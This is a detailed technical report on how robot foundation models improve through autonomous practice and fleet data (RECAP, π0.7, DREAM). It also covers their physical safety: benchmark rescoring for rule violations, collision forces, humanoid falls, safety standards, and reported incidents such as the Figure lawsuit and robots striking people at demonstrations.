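At 50 commands a second, 50 steps take one second. Suppose the network predicts 1,000 remaining steps, and a second later it predicts 920. The robot has used 50 steps to get 80 steps closer, so A = −920 − 50 + 1,000 = 30. If it fumbles the shirt and the prediction rises to 1,010, A is −60. (The real values are rescaled to lie between −1 and 0.)

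The software labels an action "Advantage: positive" if its score exceeds a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's recent practice counts as positive. They label all human corrections positive because they assume experts correct well. The VLA then trains on everything, including the failures, with the label as part of its prompt. When the robot is operating, the engineers always prompt it with the positive label.

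To see why this changes the robot's behaviour, suppose the policy picks up a sleeve by the cuff in 80% of attempts and by the shoulder in the other 20%. Also suppose that a quarter of the cuff grasps and all of the shoulder grasps earn a positive label. Positively labelled cuff grasps then make up 20% of all attempts (0.8 × 0.25), and so do positively labelled shoulder grasps (0.2 × 1). A network prompted with the positive label will reproduce that even split, so it will use the better shoulder grasp half the time instead of a fifth of the time.

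Each round restarts from the pretrained model and trains on all the data collected so far, to keep errors from accumulating across rounds. The baseline is the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations of the task but before any practice, so the comparison measures the effect of practice.

| Task | Time limit | Result after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | Over 90% success, throughput up by about 50% |
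| Folding varied laundry, scored on a button-up shirt | 500 s | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved, success below 90% |
| Making a double espresso | 200 s | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved, success above 90% |
| Assembling boxes | 600 s | Throughput doubled, about 90% success at folding and at labelling |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar up | 200 s | 97% success |

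Throughput is the number of successful tasks per hour, so it depends on both reliability and speed. Cutting failures from 30% to 15% would by itself raise throughput by 21% (0.85/0.70). Doubling throughput would also require the robot to work about 65% faster. Much of the gain on the harder tasks may therefore have come from speed, which corrections barely improve.

The T-shirt policy improved without any corrections, using two rounds of 300 attempts each on four robots. The two rounds would have taken about 33 robot-hours if every attempt had lasted the full 200 seconds. Box assembly used 600 unassisted and 360 corrected attempts per round, or up to 320 robot-hours over two rounds. Throughput on boxes fell after the first round and doubled only after the second, so a company that stopped after one round could have concluded that practice made the policy worse.

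How the data is used also matters. On the T-shirt task, Amin and colleagues applied two established reinforcement-learning methods to the same recordings, and both fell far short of RECAP's throughput. One of them, which gives little weight to poor attempts, produced much slower policies.

The company also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours and used the method to assemble boxes for real packaging in a factory. These runs suggest that the robots can work for long periods, but the success rates were measured in the shorter tests.

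### How π0.7 absorbed autonomous runs

RECAP produces a specialist model for each task. Ai and colleagues combined the specialists' experience in one general model, π0.7, by including in its training data the runs that π∗0.6 made while it was learning.

π0.7's labels for quality and mistakes let it learn from failures without imitating them. The speed label gives the length of each attempt, rounded to the nearest 500 steps, and at run time the engineers ask for a speed that only the fastest 15% of recordings reached. These labels work like RECAP's positive label, but people supply the quality scores and one score covers a whole attempt.

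π0.7 roughly matched the specialists' success rates on the four main tasks, and it had higher throughput on boxes and varied laundry. Ai and colleagues then trained a version without the autonomous evaluation runs. It did worse on all four tasks, mostly in throughput. A version that kept the runs but lost the labels also did worse, so the model needed both.

The team did not remove an equal amount of other data as a control, so part of the drop may come from having less data on these tasks. Some of the benefit also comes from copying robots that had already practised them. The comparison covers only skills in the training data, and it can't show whether autonomous runs help in unfamiliar rooms or with unfamiliar jobs.

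### Practice in a scan of the workplace

DREAM, from the University of Tokyo, adapts a policy to a new site without practice on the physical robot. Someone films the workspace for about a minute, and the software rebuilds it as a 3D scene aligned with the robot's real position and cameras. A language model turns the instruction, such as "put the blue block into the red bowl", into a goal from a fixed vocabulary. A conventional planner works out 50 ways to do the task in simulation. The software shifts and recombines these into 1,000 demonstrations with varied object positions, renders the camera images and fine-tunes the VLA on them.

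Sato and colleagues compared this with 100 teleoperated demonstrations in the same workspace. The table gives successes in 15 real trials for π0.5 and for SmolVLA, a smaller model.

| Policy and task | 100 teleoperated | 1,000 generated |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, block into bowl | 13 | 14 |
| π0.5, two fruits onto plate | 12 | 13 |
| SmolVLA, block into bowl | 11 | 12 |
| SmolVLA, two fruits onto plate | 4 | 1 |
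| Total | 40 of 60 | 40 of 60 |

The generated data did as well overall, but in three of the four comparisons the results differ by a single trial. Sato and colleagues compare two kinds of adaptation without a score for the unadapted models, so their results don't show how much of the gap either kind closed.

DREAM saves human effort. It needed 36 minutes of preparation for the block task and 95 for the fruit task, nearly all of it computer time, and then a few seconds for each demonstration. Generating demonstrations became faster than teleoperating after 73 on the block task and 168 on the fruit task. Those figures imply that each teleoperated demonstration took about half a minute, so a person could record 100 in about an hour. Generating the 1,000 demonstrations probably took longer, but nobody had to teleoperate the robot.

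The method assumes a fixed tabletop and rigid objects. On the longer fruit task, the planner's success rate fell from 100% to 62%, and only about a third of the recombined demonstrations passed the software's checks. A kitchen with drawers, cloths and liquids would be much harder.

### How a fleet-data loop works

Fleet data is a collection of recordings from many deployed robots or vehicles, returned to the developer for training. Carmakers built the loop first, and Tesla is the best-known example because its customers' cars supply recordings. The usual steps are these:

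1. A trigger marks a moment worth keeping, such as hard braking, a driver taking over, or a disagreement between two parts of the software. On a robot, it could be a dropped object or a call to an operator.
2. The machine uploads a short clip, because sending everything would cost too much. Engineers can also ask the fleet for more examples of one situation.
3. People or larger models label the clips, and engineers add them to the training set.
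4. The new version has to pass regression tests, which repeat situations that earlier versions handled, to check that it has not lost an ability.
5. The company sends the new version to a few machines and then to the rest.

A carmaker can also run new software in the background while a person drives and compare its choices with the driver's. Home robots rarely allow this, because a person controls the robot's arms only when an operator is steering. Car owners produce hours of skilled demonstrations in ordinary driving, whereas a robot company must pay for demonstrations or persuade customers to book operators.

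Regression tests also take more time for robots. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in a policy's success rate from 95% to 90%, a team needs about 435 runs of each version. If each run takes five minutes, that is about 36 robot-hours per version for one chore. Replaying old recordings can't replace these runs, because a new policy would have moved differently and the recordings don't show what would have happened next. Developers can do part of the testing in simulators, but simulators predict small drops in success poorly.

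Waymo's school-bus defect, which arrived with a software release, shows why the tests matter even with a mature loop.

Few results from robot fleets have been published. Physical Intelligence, whose models the robot company Weave uses, reports that adding Weave's data to π0.6's pretraining reduced missed grasps by 42% and interventions by 50%. This is the right kind of comparison, but the figures are percentage reductions reported by the developer. Halving interventions could mean going from ten an hour to five, or from two a day to one.

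Physical Intelligence also published an account by Ultra, which makes warehouse robots. One Ultra robot packed customer orders for a full shift at "96.4% autonomy". If that is a share of working time, the robot would need about 17 minutes of help in an eight-hour shift, and one operator could serve at most 27 such robots. The figure covers one shift at one site, and an average over many shifts would be more informative.

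Tesla's plan to collect data with its first production Optimus robots and 1X's use of operator sessions are also fleet loops. Neither company included a measured improvement in its announcement.

### Whether the gains hold elsewhere

A study that tests only at the practice site can't show whether practice narrowed or widened the gap. The invented figures below illustrate both possibilities for a robot that practises in the laboratory.

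| | Practice site | New site | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| After practice, if the gain is mostly local | 90% | 55% | 35 points |
| After practice, if the gain carries over | 90% | 85% | 5 points |

In the middle row, the robot is better in every setting, but the gap has more than tripled. A developer that reported only the first column would publish the same result in both cases.

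Few studies fill in the second column. Luo and colleagues tried some disturbances, such as moving the motherboard during insertion or forcing the gripper open, and the policies recovered. But they say they did not vary the conditions extensively or test in unstructured environments. HIL-SERL's design should help with moved objects, because the policy receives the gripper's position relative to its starting point and issues movements relative to its current one. It helps much less with new lighting or a new background. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) argues that recent work combining human corrections with reinforcement learning does not explicitly consider visual robustness.

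Amin and colleagues come closer, with a robot that folded unfamiliar laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours without interruption. The result is encouraging, but they don't give a success rate or test the policy from before practice in the same home, so it doesn't show how much of the ability came from practice. Sato and colleagues varied the object positions but stayed in the workspace they had scanned.

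If the gains are mostly local, developers could still repeat the practice at every site. HIL-SERL's training took about two hours per task on average, a short time for a factory that repeats one insertion thousands of times a day. At that rate, a household with 50 chores would need about 100 hours with a person standing by, and possibly more after moving house. Developers could instead pool practice from many sites, as with π0.7. Training on demonstrations from more places helped π0.5 in unfamiliar rooms, so practice from more places may help too, but tests on practised tasks cannot show whether it does.

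### What practice costs

After every attempt, a robot or a person has to return the task to its starting state. A robot can sometimes do this with a scripted movement, but a person has to crumple a shirt or flatten a box again. If a reset takes 30 seconds, 300 laundry attempts need 2.5 hours of resetting.

The robot also needs feedback on each attempt. Amin and colleagues had people rate several aspects of each attempt's quality. HIL-SERL, by Luo and colleagues, used an automatic classifier that was more than 95% accurate on its test images, but a policy that learns by trial and error can pick up behaviour that the classifier wrongly accepts as success. The team sometimes had to collect extra examples to correct such errors. They also warn against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success early in training, because the Q network then overestimates how well the policy is doing.

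Early in reinforcement learning, a robot moves nearly at random, so HIL-SERL uses a low-level controller to limit how hard the arm can push, and a person watches throughout. RECAP suits deployment better because it starts from a policy that already behaves sensibly and strays little from it. However, Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the robot therefore explores little and depends on chance variation and human corrections to find new solutions. Hundreds of hours of practice also wear out gripper pads and cables, so the robot behaves slightly differently than it did in the early recordings.

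A robot's experience consists mainly of situations it already handles. Suppose that 1% of a fleet's jobs involve a difficult situation in which the robots fail 60% of the time, and that they fail 5% of the time otherwise. Out of 10,000 jobs, the robots succeed in 40 of the 100 difficult ones and 9,405 of the rest. If the developer trains only on successes, difficult jobs make up 0.4% of the data, less than half their real share. If it saves only failures, they make up 11%. Triggers that save data after a failure therefore help a great deal, provided that the robot detects the failure. A robot that delivers the wrong object without fumbling sets off no trigger, and the job may enter the training data as a success.

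Customers and companies also filter the data. An owner who has seen the robot struggle with fitted sheets will stop asking it to fold them, and a company that withdraws its robots from difficult places stops receiving recordings from them. To find out whether the robot has improved there, the developer has to deliberately send it back under supervision.

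## Injury risk and tests of physical safety

Benchmarks usually check only where the objects end up. Most would record a success if a robot hit a person nearby and then put a cup in the cupboard, and a failure if it stopped before touching anything, even though nobody was harmed. Measuring harm therefore requires a separate record of what happened during the run.

### Rescoring runs by what happened along the way

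Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, rescored the two best policies from the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, the simulated household-robot competition. They reran the winner, RLC, and the runner-up, Comet, on 20 chores such as canning food and clearing plates. The competition's own score is the share of a chore's sub-goals that hold at the end. Their safety score is

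sQ = (1/N) Σ g_i · p_i · h_i

where N is the number of sub-goals and g_i is 1 if sub-goal i holds at the end. The placement term p_i falls to 0 if an object that should stand upright is tilted by more than 30 degrees, and the handling term h_i falls to 0 if the robot dropped or mishandled something fragile, electrical, full or cooked. In one example, a robot puts three appliances in a cabinet but leaves the door open, which earns 3 points out of 4. It dropped the mixer on the way, so its safety score is 2 out of 4.

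Another version adds a sub-goal for each supporting object, such as a chopping board, and the robot loses that sub-goal if it knocks the object down or moves it more than 10 cm. These sub-goals start out satisfied, which raises every score, so the fair comparison is with the score the policy would have had if it had disturbed none of the objects.

| Average score, from 0 to 1 | RLC | Comet |
|---|---|---|
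| Competition score | 0.256 | 0.192 |
| After penalties for mishandled objects | 0.239 | 0.173 |
| With supporting objects, if none had been disturbed | 0.395 | 0.338 |
| With supporting objects, as the robot left them | 0.356 | 0.304 |

The penalties look small partly because a policy can lose only the points it has earned. Comet averaged 4.8 violations per run when cooking bacon, but its score stayed at 0.057 because the violations affected sub-goals it had already missed. Across the 20 chores, each policy averaged about 0.9 violations per run.

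*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested many more policies in two simulated benchmarks. Its software checks each run against up to eight rules, skipping any that the task requires the robot to break. The limits include 200 newtons of contact force, 5 mm of movement for an object the robot should leave alone and 15 degrees of tilt for an object it is carrying. The force limit comes from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that work beside people.

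On LIBERO, the fifteen policies with success rates above 90% still broke a rule in 18–28% of runs. The table divides the results of five policies on simulated kitchen tasks, with 900 runs per policy, into four shares calculated from the published rates.

| Policy | Success, no rule broken | Success, rule broken | Failure, no rule broken | Failure, rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 23.1% | 20.0% | 28.9% | 28.0% |
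| GR00T N1.6 | 29.0% | 24.6% | 22.0% | 24.4% |
| PRTS | 33.7% | 30.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| WorldDreamer | 37.2% | 31.1% | 11.7% | 20.0% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 44.2% | 37.7% | 5.9% | 12.2% |

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completed almost twice as many tasks as GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 without breaking a rule, and also almost twice as many while breaking one. About half of each policy's runs included a violation, so the success rate did not predict how often a policy broke a rule. On other simulated tasks, however, *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) found that 12.5% of the strongest policy's successes were unsafe, against 37.5% of ACT's. Better policies are therefore sometimes safer, but not reliably.

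A policy that breaks safety rules less often can still break them more severely. Fan and colleagues score the depth of a violation from 0 at the limit to 1 at a severe level, which is 400 newtons for contact force. On the kitchen tasks, π0 had the fewest unsafe successes of nine policies, at 12.3% of runs, but the deepest violations.

The simulations contain no people, so a broken rule does not represent an injury, and some violations, such as pushing a salt shaker 6 mm, would not hurt anyone. On one task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every policy broke a rule, which suggests that the rule or the task needs changing. Simulators also lose detail in brief impacts. On a physical SO-101 arm, Fan and colleagues judged from video that 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe, but the sample is too small to estimate a rate.

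### From an unfamiliar scene to an injury

A robot that learned to wipe tables from recordings with nobody else in view may not recognise a child's hand on the table in a new home as something to avoid, and so may predict a movement that passes through it. If no other part of the robot checks the movement, the arm carries it out.

π0.5 is a concrete case. Its published control system has no collision detection, as Black and colleagues acknowledge, and a simple controller pushes the arm towards the network's target with a force of roughly

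force = K × (target position − actual position) − D × speed

where K sets how stiffly the arm moves towards its target and D damps the movement. Take an invented stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre. If the target lies 20 cm beyond the child's hand, the arm presses on the hand with 200 newtons once it has stopped moving. The controller cannot distinguish a hand from a stiff drawer, and it pushes harder the farther the target moves away.

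With this design, avoiding a collision depended largely on the same network that could misread the scene. That doesn't mean π0.5 was dangerous in its tests, because motors have their own limits and people usually stand by during research trials. Delay adds to the problem, since π0.7 can move for 0.3 to 0.5 seconds before it responds to a new image. In that time, a hand moving at half a metre per second travels 15 to 25 cm.

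Recognising a hazard may not be enough either. *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) examined three VLAs on video frames that led up to household accidents. As the accident approached, the layers that process images and language reacted more strongly, but the layers that produce movement reacted less. Two of the models, GR00T N1.7 and VLA-JEPA, tended to move the gripper towards the danger. The reaction in the image and language layers shrank to about a third after a control for moving objects and changes in appearance, which means that much of it was a response to motion. The models were also given only a vague instruction to complete the household task, and they normally reach towards objects. The result raises a concern about the link between seeing and acting, but it does not measure how often a robot would hurt someone.

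### Protective layers

Engineers can limit the damage a bad prediction does without improving the policy. The simplest limit is on speed. If a robot's hand has an effective mass m and speed v, and it hits something that compresses like a spring of stiffness k, its energy of motion goes into the spring, so

½mv² = F²/2k, and the peak force is F = v √(mk)

With invented values of 4 kg, 1 metre per second and 40,000 newtons per metre, the peak force is 400 newtons. Halving the speed halves the force to 200 newtons. Padding that makes the contact four times softer has the same effect, which is why designers use soft covers and joints that give way. Speed limits make chores slower, and neither padding nor lower speed helps much if the robot traps someone against a wall and keeps pushing, so the robot also needs a separate limit on force.

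Barriers like those at BMW remove the problem by keeping people away, but they don't suit a home. If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot hand moving at 0.5 metres per second, and the robot needs half a second to stop, it has to begin stopping when they are about a metre apart. A robot that followed this rule in a small kitchen would rarely finish a task and could never hand anyone a cup.

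A company can also block hazardous tasks, as 1X has done with cooking on NEO. But a robot that isn't allowed to cook could still knock over a hot pan while tidying or, if it has the wrong goal, pick up a knife it was supposed to leave alone.

Another option is a separate program that watches for danger. Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HomeSafe-Bench*, built a monitor that analyses video while the robot works, because they regard slow perception and missing common sense as important causes of household accidents. Fan and colleagues found that, in runs with excessive force, the longest spell above the limit typically lasted one control step on LIBERO and four in the kitchen simulator, at most 200 milliseconds. A monitor might catch a tilted pot, which tends to stay tilted, but these spells are so short that it has little chance of preventing a blow after the force starts to rise.

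Training can reduce the number of unsafe movements. Fan and colleagues collected 607 pairs of successful π0.5 runs, each with a safe and an unsafe run from the same starting position, and trained the policy to prefer the safe one. Runs without a violation rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% over three training attempts, while task success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The tests used the same suite of tasks as the training, so they don't show whether the improvement would hold in a new kitchen.

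### Why an emergency stop can make a humanoid fall

An industrial arm bolted to the floor can usually cut power and hold still with brakes, but a two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright. If it cuts its motors after a collision, it may fall on someone, and if it keeps them running, it may continue the movement that caused the collision, as Kiến Thức's *Robot Nga gây tranh cãi khi lao về phía khách hàng* explains.

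A fall can be much worse than the blow that triggered the stop. If a 35 kg robot 1.3 metres tall topples like a rigid pole, its centre of mass drops 0.65 metres, which releases about 223 joules (35 × 9.81 × 0.65), compared with 2 joules for the 4 kg hand in the earlier example. The robot's head reaches the floor at √(3 × 9.81 × 1.3), or about 6 metres per second.

A safer response is for the robot to stop its arms, step back or crouch, and cut power only when it is low and stable. This requires a working balance controller and sensors, which may be what failed. A wheeled robot with a wide base avoids most of this problem.

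Buyers currently bear the risk of injuries and damage from falls, according to AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026). According to The Robot Report, a study group of the engineering association IEEE has called for stability metrics, test methods and rules for how a robot should fall.

### What the standards cover

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies and concludes that safety standards lag behind the technology. A humanoid may not be covered by a standard because of where it works or how it moves.

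| Document | What it covers | What it leaves out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1:2025 | Industrial robots | Consumer and service robots, and places open to the public | Published in February 2025 |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots for personal and commercial use | Industrial and medical robots | Final draft in June 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Self-balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public | Homes, and robots that an operator steers all the time | Committee draft in June 2026 |
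| IEC 63682 | Household robots | – | Draft in January 2026 |
| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Machinery sold in the EU | – | Adopted in 2023, to apply from January 2027 |

ISO 10218 is the main standard for factory robots. Its requirements include an emergency stop and a speed cap of 250 millimetres per second while someone programs the robot by hand. The ISO (2025) edition excludes robots that children or other members of the public can reach, and it doesn't deal with the risks of a robot that moves around, according to the ISO proposal for the balancing-robot standard.

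The revised edition of ISO 13482, ISO's standard for service robots, is the closest fit for a home humanoid. It sets requirements for physical contact with people and for the reliability of safety functions. In June 2026 the 2014 edition was still in force and the revision was awaiting approval. The revision may have been published since, as Intertek's *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300* advertises training on a 2026 edition. Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, argues that existing standards overlook stability and contact with untrained users, which are what most distinguish a home humanoid from an older service robot.

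The draft standard ISO 25785-1 addresses balance in robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", but only in industrial settings. Work on it began in July 2025, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, and the three-year timetable points to publication around mid-2028. A separate draft safety standard, BSI's *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026), covers robots in homes.

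ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. The EU regulation is law, and as adopted it requires an outside body to assess machinery in which a self-evolving, machine-learning system performs a safety function. A robot with a learned policy and a fixed, conventionally programmed force limiter might therefore not need this assessment. A robot whose policy no longer changes after training might also be exempt, depending on how regulators interpret "self-evolving". The Institute for Standardization of Serbia lists the regulation among the laws related to the revised ISO 13482, so following that standard may become one way to show compliance.

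### Incidents and allegations

The most serious allegations concern Figure. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company on 21 November 2025, claiming that it fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He says he warned them that the robots could fracture a human skull. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reports that the complaint cites impact tests in which Figure 02 produced more than twice the force needed for such a fracture. The complaint also describes a malfunctioning robot that narrowly missed an employee and punched a steel refrigerator door, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep according to Futurism and three-quarters of an inch deep according to Robotics & Automation News.

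Figure denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). His account is one side of an employment dispute. Even if the force figures are right, they describe what the robot's arm can do, and any machine that lifts heavy objects can hurt people. The important question is whether something other than the learned policy keeps the robot from using that strength near a person.

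Most of the other incidents come from public demonstrations:

- In China in June 2026, a humanoid kicked a child in the stomach during a martial-arts show. Engineers said the robot was working "as intended", according to Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*. Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, calls the kick accidental and says the episode ended well.
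- At another show in China, a dancing Unitree G1, which weighs 35 kg, turned towards the front row and struck a child in the face, according to Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026).
- In September 2026, a robot kicked the engineer who was operating it and knocked the remote control from his hands. He was unhurt, and the developers gave no cause, according to Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns*.
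- In an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, a customer pushed a humanoid, which then moved towards him, kicking and swinging its arms until staff restrained it. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* notes that the movements could have come from a program, a contact sensor or a remote operator. Kiến Thức suggests that the robot may have been trying to regain its balance.

None of these cases is good evidence about robot foundation models, because no report establishes that a general-purpose learned policy was controlling the robot. A robot can run a dance or martial-arts routine without checking for people nearby, which would be consistent with the phrase "as intended". Infobae attributes most documented incidents to software or calibration faults.

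Conventional robots hurt people too. At Tesla's Texas factory, a robot for moving aluminium parts pinned an engineer and drew blood from his back and arm. He had not realised that one of three robots was still switched on, according to witnesses cited by The Information. Fortune (2023) dates the incident to 2021, while Infobae places it in 2023. Tesla did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Switching the robot off would have prevented the injury, but a home robot has to work while people are within reach, so its owner can't turn it off whenever someone comes near.

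### What a missing injury rate leaves open

No humanoid company appears to have published injuries per robot-hour. Viral videos are not enough to calculate the rate, because they miss incidents that nobody filmed and don't show how many hours robots worked without harming anyone.

Suppose a home robot causes one harmful event, meaning a bad bruise or worse, in every 10,000 hours of use. A household that runs it for two hours a day would expect one event in about 14 years and might reasonably consider it safe. Across 10,000 such households, the robots would cause about 730 harmful events a year.

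A short trial would probably miss this risk. At the same rate, a robot would have an 88% chance of working 1,250 hours, the length of Figure 02's work at BMW, without a harmful event. By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 hours without an event to rule out a rate this high with 95% confidence. Thirty robots working two hours a day would need 500 days to reach that total.

Supervision can hide the risk even in a long trial, as with Tesla's supervised driving software. If a person with a stop button prevented nine out of ten harmful events in the trial that produced the rate of one per 10,000 hours, unsupervised robots would cause 20 a day in the same homes.
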